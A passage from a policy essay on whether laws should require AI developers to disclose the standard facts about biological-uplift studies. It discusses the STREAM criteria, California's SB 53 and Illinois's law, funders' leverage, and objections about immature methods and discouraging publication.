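No company has to make that promise, and both states encourage but do not require disclosures that match best practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that this remains true of the Illinois law as signed. But customers, journalists and regulators could at least ask a company why its framework omits the standard.

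Journals could refuse to publish an uplift study until it covered all sixteen items, which would help with academic work but not with model reports. Funders have more influence over joint studies. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio could have made a complete report a condition of their support for the laboratory study, and other funders could do so for the next one. Funders could also pay the attester so that the developer doesn't have to.

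Government institutes would gain influence if developers adopted STREAM's remedy, because developers would then need someone to write the statements. An institute could refuse to provide one until the public version included everything in the "almost always publishable" column. A developer could then go to a less strict evaluator, so the institutes would do better to agree on one list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would be a natural place to do that.

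### Binding rules now or later

California's legislators argued in SB 53 that binding rules were needed because, although the major AI companies already published safety frameworks, not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what can happen when companies control the evidence about their own products. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. These cases show that commercial pressure can lead companies to manipulate or hide evidence, but not that AI companies are doing so.

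In medicine, sponsors posted far more results once the law required them to. A law would also hold competitors to the same reporting rules, so none would attract criticism just for disclosing more than its rivals.

The most common objection is that the methods are too immature to write into law. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it. If a legislature had required every uplift study in 2023 to have a control group with ordinary internet search, researchers would still have had to make that comparison after search results began to include AI answers, when it no longer meant what the law's drafters had intended.

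That is a good reason not to legislate about control groups, sample sizes or significance thresholds, but it is a weak argument against requiring disclosure. A requirement to report what the control group could use would have worked just as well after search engines changed, and readers could have seen when the comparison changed.

The risk that rules will discourage publication is harder to dismiss, because it applies to disclosure as well. Uplift studies are expensive, and a company that must report sixteen items if it runs one, and none if it doesn't, may run a benchmark instead. Nobody has measured whether this would happen. A rule like the one STREAM has for human baselines would reduce the temptation. Under STREAM, a developer that doesn't include a human baseline must explain why, and earns full credit only if it gives supporting details, such as the rough cost. A law could require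 the same explanation from a developer that claims its model gives novices little help but hasn't run an uplift study.

The work of writing the report is unlikely to deter many companies. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. Fear of being sued over an honest mistake could be a stronger deterrent, but SB 53 already exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

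Legislators could therefore start with a narrow rule. Whenever a developer cites an uplift study as evidence about a model's risk, it would have to publish the facts that are almost always safe to publish and account for the rest under item 16. Researchers could still choose their methods, and a standards body could revise the list of facts as methods improved.
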